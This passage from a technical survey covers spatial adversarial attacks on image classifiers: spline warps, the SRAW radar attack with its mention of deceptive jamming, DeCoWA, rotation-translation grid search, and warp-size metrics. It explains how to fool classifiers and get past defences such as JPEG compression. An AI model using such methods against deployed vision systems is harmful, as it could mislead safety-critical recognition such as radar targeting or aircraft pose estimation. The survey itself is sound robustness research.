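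$$g(u,v) = c_0 + c_1 u + c_2 v + \sum_{i} w_i\, r_i^2 \ln r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from $(u,v)$ to $P_i$. The first three terms are an affine map of the whole image, and the sum adds the bending. The function must send every control point to its new position, which gives $N$ equations. Three more conditions on the weights $w_i$ keep the bending terms from duplicating the affine part. A 3×3 grid leads to twelve linear equations in twelve unknowns for the horizontal coordinate and twelve for the vertical. The displacement at every pixel is then a fixed linear combination of the offsets, so the gradient reaches the offsets by a matrix multiplication.

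Suppose an image is 90 pixels wide and has nine control points, 30 pixels apart, at the centres of a 3×3 grid of cells. If the attacker moves only the middle point, by 3 pixels, the equations give a displacement of 1.7 pixels halfway to the next point in the same row and none at that next point. Beyond the outer points the displacement reverses direction, reaching 0.7 pixel at the image's edge in that row. Moving one control point therefore affects the whole picture, including places the attacker has no reason to disturb.

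The spacing of the control points sets how smooth the warp is, as σ does for the blur. Neighbouring points can move in opposite directions, so the field can reverse over one spacing. On a 224-pixel photograph, the spacing is about 75 pixels with a 3×3 grid and 22 with a 10×10 grid, which is still coarser than the 12 pixels for the blurred field. A finer grid lets the attacker warp separate parts of an object differently, and with one control point per pixel the attack becomes a flow field again. If the limit on the offsets exceeds half the spacing, neighbouring points can change places and the image folds.

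Some attacks therefore combine control points with a penalty. *AutoFFS* (2026) adapts a targeted attack to plan facial feminisation surgery. It shifts a three-dimensional grid of control points until a group of classifiers assigns the warped scan to the target class, giving the most weight to the classifier whose prediction is hardest to change. Its objective still includes two smoothness terms, one of which measures bending energy.

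### SRAW: a tighter limit on the target than on the background

*SRAW-Attack*, published in January 2026, applies thin-plate splines to synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from radar echoes. Maps of the sensitive regions of classifiers for such images suggest that they can rely heavily on the clutter around a vehicle. To exploit this, SRAW places a control point at the centre of each cell in a 3×3 grid. The middle cell holds the target, and its control point may move only a short distance, while the eight background points may move farther.

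Each step of the attack averages the gradient over several warped copies of the image, adds momentum from earlier steps and moves the offsets to raise the loss. It then projects the offsets back within the two limits. A coarser grid would not separate the target from the background, and according to the SRAW paper, a finer one added freedom without benefit.

The tight limit applies to only one point, though, and the rest of the target moves more. If the eight outer points all shift by the same distance and the middle one stays put, the spline equations shift the middle of each side of the central cell by 43% of that distance and its corners by 62%. A vehicle that fills the cell would bend noticeably even though the middle control point never moved.

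SRAW was tested on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of vehicle, against eight networks with test accuracies of 96% to nearly 100%. With full access to each network, SRAW fooled them on an average of 78.62% of the images they had classified correctly, from 70.59% for a ConvNeXt to 85.94% for a Swin transformer. Eight earlier attacks averaged between 69.62% and 74.11%, and SRAW had the highest rate on every network.

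That margin is hard to interpret. PGD with pixel noise reached only 72.95% on undefended networks, much less than expected from an attacker with full access and a generous budget, so the noise budget may have been small. There is also no common unit for comparing a pixel bound with a limit on control points. The comparison leaves out stAdv and ADef, so it can't show whether nine control points do better or worse than a full flow field.

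The quality scores are somewhat useful because they compare the altered images themselves. SRAW scored 0.293 on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, against 0.344 to 0.472 for the other attacks (lower is better). It also had the best structural similarity, 0.572, though no attack came close to 1, which means identical. Four of the eight earlier attacks scored better than SRAW on peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares images pixel by pixel. A warp tends to do badly on that measure because moving an edge slightly changes the pixels beside it a lot.

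Defences designed for noise showed a clearer difference. On a ResNet, JPEG compression of the input cut PGD's success rate from 79.13% to 46.24%, but SRAW's only from 81.73% to 78.60%. Compression discards fine detail but does not move displaced edges back. Adversarial training against PGD lowered SRAW's rate to 62.95% and left every other attack at 50.42% or less.

Loosening either displacement limit generally made the attack succeed more often and the images look more altered. The developers concede that producing such a warp physically, in the radar signal itself, remains difficult, and they name deceptive jamming as one possible route.

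### Distortions that nobody optimised

Many papers use "elastic" for a random warp that does not depend on the model. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) recommended adding distorted copies of the training images to the training set, and used random elastic distortions on handwritten digits. It was among the first papers to do so, according to *Unlocking Robust Semantic Segmentation Performance via Label-only Elastic Deformations* (2025). In medical imaging, such distortions now imitate anatomical differences between patients.

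Random elastic warps are also used to test classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, present ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet validation images with simulated damage such as blur and fog. An early version of the benchmark, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), includes an elastic transformation that stretches or contracts small regions. It is one of 15 corruption types, each at five levels of severity. The images are generated once, without using any classifier, and every classifier is tested on the same ones. The score therefore measures average behaviour under elastic damage and doesn't estimate behaviour under the worst warp.

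Blurring makes the gap between random and worst-case warps unusually wide. At σ = 3, a random $W$ typically displaces a pixel by 0.05ε, about an eighteenth of what the optimiser can reach within the same bound. To reach ε, nearly all the entries around a pixel must point the same way, which almost never happens at random. To make a random warp visible, a designer has to scale up the blurred field, and even then it displaces the edges that matter to the classifier only by chance.

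Kang and colleagues compared random and optimised versions of four other attacks, including simulated fog and snow. The random versions barely affected the classifier, while the optimised ones produced confident errors. In the snow attack, the optimised flakes were fainter than the random ones but did more damage. The comparison did not include the elastic attack, so the argument for warps depends on the arithmetic. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defence that attackers had already bypassed gave substantial protection against common perturbations, so a model can do well in a random test and still fail against an optimised attack.

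### Warps that help to craft pixel noise

Warps can also help an attacker compute noise for an image that isn't warped in the end. An attacker without access to the target model can compute noise on a surrogate, a model they do have access to, and hope that it fools the target too. This noise tends to fit the quirks of the surrogate. Randomly warping the image while computing the noise helps it transfer to the target, because the noise then has to work on many versions of the image.

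In 2024, Lin, Luo and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, did this with thin-plate splines. At each step their attack, DeCoWA, gives the control points random offsets ξ and then adjusts ξ to *lower* the surrogate's loss, so that the warp doesn't destroy the content of the image. It computes the gradient for the noise δ through several such warps, averages the results and updates δ within an L-infinity bound:

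$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \min_{\xi}\; L\big(T(x+\delta;\,\xi),\,y\big).$$

Here $T$ is the warp and ε is a bound on pixel values. SRAW moves its control points to raise the loss, while DeCoWA moves them to lower it. DeCoWA's final image is $x+\delta$, with every pixel in its original place, so a defence against warps would have no warp to resist. The SRAW paper still describes DeCoWA as a spline-based attack and includes it in its comparison, where it reached 71.05% with full access to the model. DeCoWA is designed to fool models the attacker can't inspect, which that test did not measure.

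The attack transfers well from convolutional networks to transformers. In tests by Lin and colleagues, noise computed on Inception-v3 cut the average accuracy of eight transformers from 93.69% to 33.97%, while the best of the other methods left it at 48.62%. When the noise was computed on ResNet-50 instead, the accuracies were 21.99% and 28.84%.

The warp doesn't have to go unnoticed here, so smoothness and flexibility matter differently. Liang and colleagues computed noise on a ResNet-50, using several kinds of random warp, and tested it on ConViT, a transformer. The noise fooled ConViT on 13.7% of images without any warp, 23.0% with elastic warps, 37.5% with thin-plate splines, 41.3% with affine maps and 49.3% with perspective maps. They conjecture that warps that bend the image disturb the direction of the gradient, whereas affine and perspective maps keep straight lines straight. The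 strength of the warp also matters. With perspective maps, the average success rate over eight models was 76.2% when the corners could move by up to 0.1 of half the image's width, 82.9% at 0.6 and 78.1% at 0.9.

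## Why does trying every small rotation and translation beat following the gradient?

Flow-field and elastic attacks need an optimiser, but a rotation-translation attack has only three numbers to choose, so an attacker can try many settings. In work released in 2017 and presented at a machine-learning conference in 2019, Engstrom and colleagues found that this brute-force search beat gradient ascent by a wide margin on all three of their datasets.

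### Three ways to search three numbers

Their attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction. That comes to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. The program interpolates bilinearly and fills any space left empty with black. The attacker wants the angle and shifts that solve

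$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta}\; L\big(T(x;\,\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big),$$

where $T$ is the transformation and $L$ the network's loss.

Grid search tries five evenly spaced values for each shift and 31 angles spaced two degrees apart, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformations. The attack succeeds if the network misclassifies any of the 775 images.

The first-order attack starts from random values of the three parameters and takes 200 PGD steps, each 1% of the parameter's range. It requires white-box access.

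Worst-of-k tries k random combinations of rotation and translation and keeps the one on which the model does worst. With k = 10, it runs the model on ten images, all of which can be chosen in advance. Like grid search, it needs only the model's outputs.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks: a small convolutional network on MNIST and residual networks on the other two datasets.

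| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched images) | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search, 775 points | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lower accuracy about as much as one random rotation and translation. Ten random draws lower it far more and take a fraction of the computation. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, even the grid takes only about twice as much as the gradient attack, since it needs 775 passes and 200 gradient steps need 400.

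The second row also matters outside security, because a single random rotation and shift lowers the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 points.

### How far ten random draws go

Suppose that a share $p$ of the allowed transformations fools the network on a given image. The chance that at least one of $k$ random draws does so is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If 10% of the transformations fool the network, ten random draws include at least one of them about 65% of the time. At 20%, that rises to about 89%. At 1%, it falls below 10%, but 775 random draws would almost certainly include one.

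Engstrom and colleagues measured the share of grid points that made the network err on each correctly classified image. The share was small for most images but 20% or more for a significant minority. On MNIST, about one in ten correctly classified digits reached 20%.

The accuracies in the table also imply this unevenness. One random transformation makes the CIFAR-10 network err on 39% of images. If every image were equally vulnerable, only 0.61 to the tenth power, or about 0.7%, would survive ten draws, but 20.1% did. Some images must fail under most transformations and others under very few, and the grid's extra computation is worthwhile for the second kind. On MNIST, the network errs on only about 6% of random draws, so fooling transformations are rare for most digits. That explains why MNIST accuracy is 73.3% under worst-of-10 but only 26.0% under the grid.

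### Why the gradient leads astray

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few sample images as they varied the angle and the sideways shift. The plots showed many separate peaks, most of them low. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. Gradient ascent climbs the peak nearest its starting point and stays there, even if the network still classifies the image correctly at the top.

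When a single ImageNet photograph was rotated, the network could misclassify it at some angles, classify it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassify it again. An attacker who finds an angle at which the network is correct therefore learns little about the angles beyond it.

For pixel noise, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD restarts reached similar losses. A likely reason for the difference is the number of dimensions. A point is a local maximum only if the loss falls in every direction from it, and this condition is easier to meet with the three parameters of a rotation and shift than with 3,072 colour values. Engstrom and colleagues also suspect that the low dimension is the cause, but they did not test this by varying the number of parameters.

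Another reason may be that the gradient describes only a small part of the range the attacker can use. Under bilinear interpolation, the gradient depends on the contrast between adjacent pixels, so it predicts the image well only while the source points move by about a pixel. The corners of a CIFAR-10 image move that far after a rotation of 2.6 degrees, and those of a 299-pixel photograph after 0.27 degrees. The allowed range of 60 degrees contains about 23 such intervals for the CIFAR-10 image and about 220 for the photograph. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because points near the centre move less and a network that responds to broad shapes will have a smoother loss.

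Short steps probably don't explain why following the gradient did worse. If each step covered its full 1% of the range, 200 steps could have crossed the whole range twice.

The comparison is limited because the gradient attack, as described, had only one random start per image. With ten starts it could have reached as many as ten peaks in the loss, but Engstrom and colleagues report no such version. Their experiment shows that a single ascent works worse than trying several rotations and translations, but not that gradients are useless when combined with random restarts.

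Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, found the same gap on other networks, which they had trained to withstand rotations. One such network kept 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a gradient attack but only 64.3% under grid search. On CIFAR-100, a network trained the same way kept 65.0% under the gradient attack and 33.4% under grid search.

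### Cropped corners, black borders and gaps in the grid

Rotating an image within a fixed frame pushes its corners out of view and leaves black triangles in their place. The network might fail because part of the picture is missing, or because its training images had no black triangles. Engstrom and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding a black border to every image before the transformation, so that nothing left the frame. They trained new networks on the padded images. The table gives grid-search accuracy for shifts, rotations, and the two combined.

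| Attack | CIFAR-10, cropped | CIFAR-10, padded | ImageNet, cropped | ImageNet, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 91.8% | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| Shifts only (25 points) | 66.2% | 83.4% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Rotations only (31 points) | 24.7% | 12.4% | 45.0% | 23.8% |
| Both (775 points) | 2.8% | 6.6% | 31.4% | 15.4% |

Cropping can't be the main cause, since the combined attack still succeeds on nearly every CIFAR-10 image when nothing leaves the frame. It may account for much of the damage from shifts on CIFAR-10, which fell from 26 points to 8 with padding. On ImageNet the padded network did worse under every attack, particularly under shifts, and Engstrom and colleagues offer no explanation. The padded and cropped networks were trained separately on different inputs, so training may explain some of the gaps.

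To test the effect of black borders, the paper filled the empty space with a mirror image of the picture instead. Under grid search, the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was below 10% either way, at 5.4% with mirrored borders and 8.1% with black ones. The 8.1% should match the 2.8% in the main results, because the set-up is nominally the same, but it is five points higher and the paper does not explain why. That discrepancy is larger than the difference between the two kinds of border, so the comparison can't settle which is harder for the network.

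Yang and colleagues' own standard CIFAR-10 network had 9.5% accuracy on a grid of the same size and range, averaged over five training runs. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is therefore left with 3% to 10% accuracy, depending on its architecture and training. The accuracy of their standard networks fell from 70.2% to 5.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 95.5% to 18.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

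The type of border does matter if the network was trained with only one type. A CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly rotated and shifted images with black borders had 59.9% accuracy against a grid attack that used black borders and 40.6% against one that used mirrored borders.

The combined grid includes every pure rotation and every pure shift from the smaller grids, so comparing the results shows whether the attacker needs to combine the two. On MNIST, shifts alone lowered accuracy by 9.5 points and rotations alone by 28.3, while the combined attack lowered it by 73.3. The model therefore classified at least 35% of the test digits correctly under every pure shift and rotation on the grid but misclassified them under some combination. On CIFAR-10, rotations alone caused most of the drop.

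A grid can also miss a fooling transformation that lies between its points. Yang and colleagues checked this with a finer grid of 7,500 transformations, using ten values for each shift and 75 for the angle. It lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points on SVHN and by 1.3 to 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which they judged small enough to keep the 775-point grid.

The finer grid search covered only networks trained to withstand rotations and shifts, and only 32-pixel images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is already down to 2.8% accuracy, so a finer grid could barely lower it further. On ImageNet, neighbouring shifts on the default grid are 12 pixels apart, and a two-degree turn moves the corners by about seven pixels. The 31.4% accuracy for ImageNet is therefore an upper bound on the true worst case, and a finer grid might lower it noticeably.

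### How small a transformation is enough?

Two other methods look for the smallest transformation that fools the network, rather than testing whether any transformation within a fixed range of 30 degrees and 3 pixels does. They therefore need a single measure of size for transformations that combine degrees, pixels and changes of scale.

The L2 distance between the original and transformed images is a poor choice, because it stops growing. Take a white 8×8 square on a black background. Once it has moved eight pixels sideways, it no longer overlaps its old position, and moving it further leaves the L2 distance unchanged. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, instead add up the small changes along the way. If the path $\gamma$ leads from the untouched image to the transformed one, its length is

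$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1 \Big\|\frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)}\Big\|_{L^2}\,dt,$$

where $I_{\gamma(t)}$ is the image at point $t$ on the path. The size of a transformation is the length of the shortest path to it, divided by the norm of the image. For the white square, each pixel of sideways movement adds 0.5 to the score, however far it has already gone. A network's invariance score is the average size of the smallest transformation that changes its label.

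Manitest finds this transformation by laying a grid over the parameters and checking its points in order of their distance from the original image until the label changes. Fawzi and Frossard used steps of half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotations and 0.1 for scale. On MNIST, a small convolutional network scored 1.7 for translations and a linear classifier scored 0.8. On CIFAR-10, their best network classified 77.3% of the original images correctly, but for a typical image, the smallest combination of shift, rotation and scaling that changed the network's answer was hardly visible.

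Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge two limits of their method. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the algorithm that computes the distances is guaranteed to converge as the grid gets finer only when distance grows at the same rate in every direction. In their setting the rates differ by more than the theory allows, even close to the untouched image, although they found the estimates accurate in practice with small steps. The 9-degree spacing is also a concern given what Engstrom and colleagues found later, because it could skip a narrow band of angles that fool the network and make the network look more invariant than it is.

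ManiFool, which Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, introduced, replaces the grid with gradient steps. Let $f$ be the correct label's lead over some other label, and let $J$ be a matrix with one column per parameter, holding the rate at which each pixel changes as that parameter changes. The direction of the step is

$$u = -(J^{T}J)^{-1}J^{T}\,\nabla f(x).$$

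This is the combination of rotation, shift and scaling whose effect on the pixels comes closest to the pixel change that would reduce the lead fastest. The algorithm chooses a step length that reduces the lead as much as possible, adds some momentum from the previous step, transforms the image and repeats until the label changes. It does this for several wrong labels and keeps the smallest successful transformation.

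Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with Manitest on 1,000 MNIST digits. For translations, the average score was 1.68 for ManiFool and 1.54 for Manitest, so ManiFool's transformations were 9% larger than necessary by Manitest's measure. Adding rotations gave scores of 1.40 and 1.33, and adding scaling as well gave 1.26 and 1.25. In that last case, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per digit and Manitest took 29.5.

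They then applied ManiFool to ImageNet networks, for which they considered Manitest too slow. Within each family of networks, deeper ones needed larger transformations to fool them. But the 16-layer VGG-16 was more invariant than the 18-layer ResNet-18, so depth was not the only factor.

Engstrom and colleagues doubt these scores. They argue that the loss has too many local peaks for a gradient method to be trusted, that nobody knows how close ManiFool comes to exhaustive search, and that its unit of distance is harder to interpret than degrees and pixels. The MNIST comparison is partial evidence against their view, because a gradient method came within 9% of a grid method on average. Unlike the gradient attack that failed in their tests, ManiFool also starts from the untouched image, adapts its step length and makes a separate attempt for each of several wrong labels.

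Their objection is stronger on ImageNet. The loss had the fewest local peaks on MNIST of the three datasets, and the reference method there was a coarse grid. On ImageNet, gradient ascent did no better than a random draw, and there is no reference to compare ManiFool with. Every transformation ManiFool returns fools the network, so its errors make networks look more robust than they are. The rankings are less reliable, because a network whose loss has more local peaks could score higher simply because the search does worse on it.

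### Global search, and tests of newer models

Some methods fall between an exhaustive grid and a local climb. They spread their queries over the whole range and concentrate on promising parts of it. GeoRobust, introduced in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), searches over rotation, shift and scale. It starts with one box that holds all the allowed settings and measures the correct label's lead at the box's centre. It then repeatedly cuts boxes into thirds and measures the lead at the new centres.

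GeoRobust decides which boxes to cut using the value $\ell(c) - K\sigma$, where $\ell(c)$ is the lead at the centre, $\sigma$ is the size of the box and $K$ is a limit on how fast the lead can change. This value is the lowest lead that the box could contain. Since $K$ is unknown, the algorithm cuts the boxes that have the lowest value for some $K$. A small $K$ favours boxes with a low lead at the centre, and a large $K$ favours big boxes that the search has barely explored. The search doesn't use the gradient, so it can't get stuck at a low peak in the loss.

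Wang and colleagues report that GeoRobust finds the worst transformation of an ImageNet photograph for a ResNet-50 in a few seconds on average. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, robustness rose with the number of parameters, and adding layers helped more than widening them. The depth result agrees with Kanbak and colleagues, but in their tests VGG-16 was less invariant than ResNet-50 despite having more parameters, so the parameter result is only a tendency.

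In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) repeated the comparison between gradient and global search outside image classification. They tested a system that locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image and computes the aircraft's position from them. To imitate the aircraft rolling, they rotated 100 images within limits that ranged from 2 to 30 degrees, and they counted a position error above 1,000 metres as a failure. Without rotation, the median error was about 200 metres.

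At every limit, GeoRobust caused the most failures, and the gradient attack, an improved version of PGD, did no better than random search. With contrast changes and rotations of up to 10 degrees allowed, the median error under the gradient attack levelled off near 500 metres, while under GeoRobust it passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing time per image. On images taken less than 2,600 metres from the runway, rotations of about 15 degrees were enough for GeoRobust to make more than 90% of the position estimates fail.

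Like Engstrom and colleagues, Theau and Ducoffe attribute the gradient attack's weakness to local peaks. But their system hinders gradient attacks in two other ways. It keeps only the most confident detection, which can switch abruptly from one candidate to another, and it assigns a fixed error of 5,000 metres whenever it misses the runway, so the gradient there is zero. The result therefore supports global search for this kind of system, but it doesn't cleanly test whether local peaks explain the gradient attack's weakness.

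The design of transformers does not remove the problem. Transformers attach a position code to each image patch, and *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) explains that this code breaks the symmetry that would otherwise make them respond consistently to rotated input. The paper aims only for a code that changes little under a small rotation. For shifts, Michaeli and Soudry measured a large loss of accuracy on XCiT using an exhaustive search like Engstrom and colleagues', over all 13 × 13 = 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction.

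There is little evidence on vision-language models. *SmoothShift* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 keeps most of its performance on clean images when a defender shifts them by a few pixels, a defense meant to disrupt pixel noise. That test measures average performance, but an attacker would choose the worst shift for each image, and the CIFAR-10 results show how much average and worst-case performance can differ.

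*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) describes tests of Gemma-3, a vision-language model, on photographs rotated by fixed angles from 45 to 270 degrees. After a 90-degree rotation, the model described a man in one portrait as female, and in another case it identified the subject as a proboscis monkey. These angles are well beyond the 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues allowed, and a few examples do not give an error rate. Nobody seems to have published a grid search over small rotations and shifts for a vision-language model, or even a worst-of-10 test, which would take only ten queries per image.

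## When is a warp small enough to count as an attack?

The attacks described so far have very different limits. ADef allows three pixels of displacement, Engstrom and colleagues allow 30 degrees of rotation, and stAdv has no fixed limit. Each rule is a substitute for a person's judgement that the warped image still deserves its original label. Many researchers also require the change to go unnoticed, which is stricter, since a photograph of a dog can be visibly tilted by 20 degrees and still deserve the label "dog".

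### Four ways to measure a warp

Alaifari and colleagues measure a warp by its largest displacement, the length of the longest arrow in the field:

$$\|f\|_T = \max_p \sqrt{(\Delta u_p)^2 + (\Delta v_p)^2}.$$

The table applies this measure, stAdv's flow loss and the parameter limits of Engstrom and colleagues to five warps of a 32×32 image.

| Warp | Largest displacement (pixels) | Flow loss | Within 30 degrees and 3 pixels? |
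|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image shifts by 3 pixels | 3 | 0 | yes |
| The whole image rotates by 1 degree | 0.38 | 69 | yes |
| The whole image rotates by 30 degrees | 11.3 | 2,054 | yes |
| A 10×10 block moves by half a pixel | 0.5 | 40 | no |
| Every pixel moves half a pixel in a random direction | 0.5 | about 2,530 | no |

The largest displacement is the same for the last two warps, although one slides a block sideways and the other roughens every outline. The flow loss distinguishes those two but is a poor measure of rotation. Under a rotation by θ, every pair of neighbours differs in displacement by 2 sin(θ/2), so a one-degree tilt that few people would notice has a higher loss than the block torn from its surroundings. The loss also grows with the number of pixels. The same one-degree tilt has about ninety times the loss on a 299-pixel photograph, so a loss value means little without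 the image size. Xiao and colleagues report a version in their appendix that is averaged over pixels and doesn't have this problem.

Parameter ranges are the easiest limits to check by eye, because anyone can rotate a photograph by 30 degrees and look at it. But they exclude all local warps, even slight ones.

Measuring the displacement field has another weakness, which Alaifari and colleagues point out themselves. Two fields of different sizes can produce the same image, so the size of a field is not a distance between images. If a pixel in the black background of a handwritten digit takes its value from another black pixel three pixels away, the largest displacement is 3 but the image is unchanged. This doesn't affect a hard limit, since an image is allowed if at least one permitted field produces it. It distorts averages, however, because a reported mean displacement may include movement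 that nobody could see.

The fourth option, a learned perceptual distance, compares the images instead of measuring the field. LPIPS, which the SRAW paper used to score its radar images, runs both images through a neural network, scales the activations at each position to unit length and adds up the differences, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines a threat model in which the attacker may change the image in any way that keeps the LPIPS distance below a bound, so the same bound covers both warps and pixel noise.

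LPIPS is itself a network, and attackers can fool it too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes a search that starts from one photograph and moves as close as possible to a different one, while keeping the LPIPS distance from the start no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The search finds images that look different to people but have a small LPIPS distance. Conversely, *R-LPIPS* (2023) reports that noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value can produce a large LPIPS distance, and proposes a hardened version of the metric. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), imperceptible noise changed which of two images a metric rated as closer to a reference, while people's opinion stayed the same.

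For a threat model, wrongly rating images as close is the worse failure, because optimising under an LPIPS bound pushes an attacker towards those images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the approach is circular, because the best measures of similar content rely on deep networks, and researchers want such a measure to test deep networks.

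### What people made of stAdv's images

Xiao and colleagues tested whether people found their warped images less realistic than the originals. They warped 600 photographs from an ImageNet-like set and showed each one beside its original for two seconds to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers then took as long as they liked to pick the more realistic image, and nobody judged more than 50 pairs. In 2,740 answers from 93 people, workers chose the warped image 47.01% of the time, with a margin of 1.96 points either way. They would have chosen perfectly realistic images 50% of the time.

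The three-point shortfall is small but probably real, because with that many independent answers, luck would typically move the result by only about one point. If the participants either recognised the warped image or guessed, they recognised it in about 6% of trials, since half of the other 94% is 47%.

That result supports the claim that these warps look natural at a glance. But participants could have noticed that the two pictures differed without knowing which was the original. They also weren't asked what the pictures showed. A slight warp seems very unlikely to change the correct label of a large photograph, but the study included no handwritten digits, where that risk is greatest.

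The result also applies only to the warps that were tested. Xiao and colleagues made their warped photographs to fool Inception-v3, an undefended network, and stAdv may produce rougher warps against a network that is harder to fool. The 47% is therefore not evidence that the images counted in a success rate against a defended model look realistic.

### When a warp changes the right answer

A limit that is too loose lets in images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how often this happens with pixel noise on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they slightly rotated and shifted training images with different labels, then used the closest match as a pattern for altering the test digit within the noise bound. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people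 then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new one.

| Noise bound (L-infinity) | Label changed, automated edits | Label changed, edits by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One defended model was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any noise up to 0.4. On the automated edits at that bound, it returned the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made edits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it counted the original label as the right answer even when an edit had turned the digit into a different one.

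These experiments used noise, and there seems to be no comparable count for warps. There is reason to expect the same problem, because a warp moves the strokes themselves, as with the 4 that ADef curled towards a 9. Under a three-pixel limit, an attacker can close a six-pixel gap at the top of a 4 by moving each side inward three pixels, in an image only 28 pixels across.

Tightening the limit doesn't solve this. A two-pixel pinch might turn a particular 4 into a 9, while shifting the whole digit by three pixels leaves it a 4. No limit can allow the shift and exclude the pinch, because it would have to be at least three pixels and also below two. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. They ask for a distance under which every image with the same label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could label new images without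 error by copying the label of the nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

Rotations can also change an image's correct label, at an angle that depends on the classes. A 6 becomes a 9 only after half a turn, far beyond the 30 degrees that Engstrom and colleagues allowed, but some road signs change meaning after a much smaller rotation. In many countries, a white arrow on a blue disc tells drivers to pass an obstacle on one side if it points diagonally down, and to turn if it points sideways. The two arrows differ by 45 degrees, so a 30-degree rotation can leave the diagonal arrow 15 degrees from sideways and 30 from its original direction. In a photograph of the whole street, the tilted pole and horizon would reveal the rotation. In a tight crop of the disc, a person would probably read the wrong instruction, so it would be hard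 to count the same answer from a classifier as an error.

Such images do more damage in training than in testing, because a model trained on them with their original labels learns wrong answers.

### Is Lp distance any better?

Warps are hard to measure, but Lp distance has problems too. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, concluded that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar. Some similar-looking pairs are far apart in Lp distance, and some pairs that are close in Lp distance look different.

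Spatial attacks show that an adversarial image need not be close to the original in pixel distance. Sharif and colleagues measured two examples from Engstrom and colleagues, a dog and a horse that networks misclassified after a slight rotation and shift. In each image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the largest change was at least 0.87, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than thirty times the customary bound of 0.5.

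To test sufficiency, they recruited 399 people and asked each to label 25 small images. One group saw untouched images, another saw images altered to fool a network while staying recognisable, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount but meant to mislead people as well. For MNIST, a member of the team made the misleading images by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible. The table shows how often people gave the correct label.

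| Dataset and size of the change | Untouched | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The CIFAR-10 rows are weaker evidence than they look, because a change of 0.1 is about three times the usual bound of 8/255 and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might not be fooled at lower thresholds. The MNIST results of Tramèr and colleagues are stronger evidence, because 0.3 is a common bound for that dataset.

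Sharif and colleagues found no good replacement for norms. The structural similarity score was only 0.36 out of 1 for the horse and its rotated copy, but 0.89 for pictures of two different animals. Combining measures doesn't automatically help. If an attacker may use either a small warp or a little noise, and each budget includes images whose true label has changed, so does the combined budget. Sharif and colleagues recommend studies with human participants alongside any metric. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) goes further and uses people's preferences instead of a norm to guide the search for an attack.

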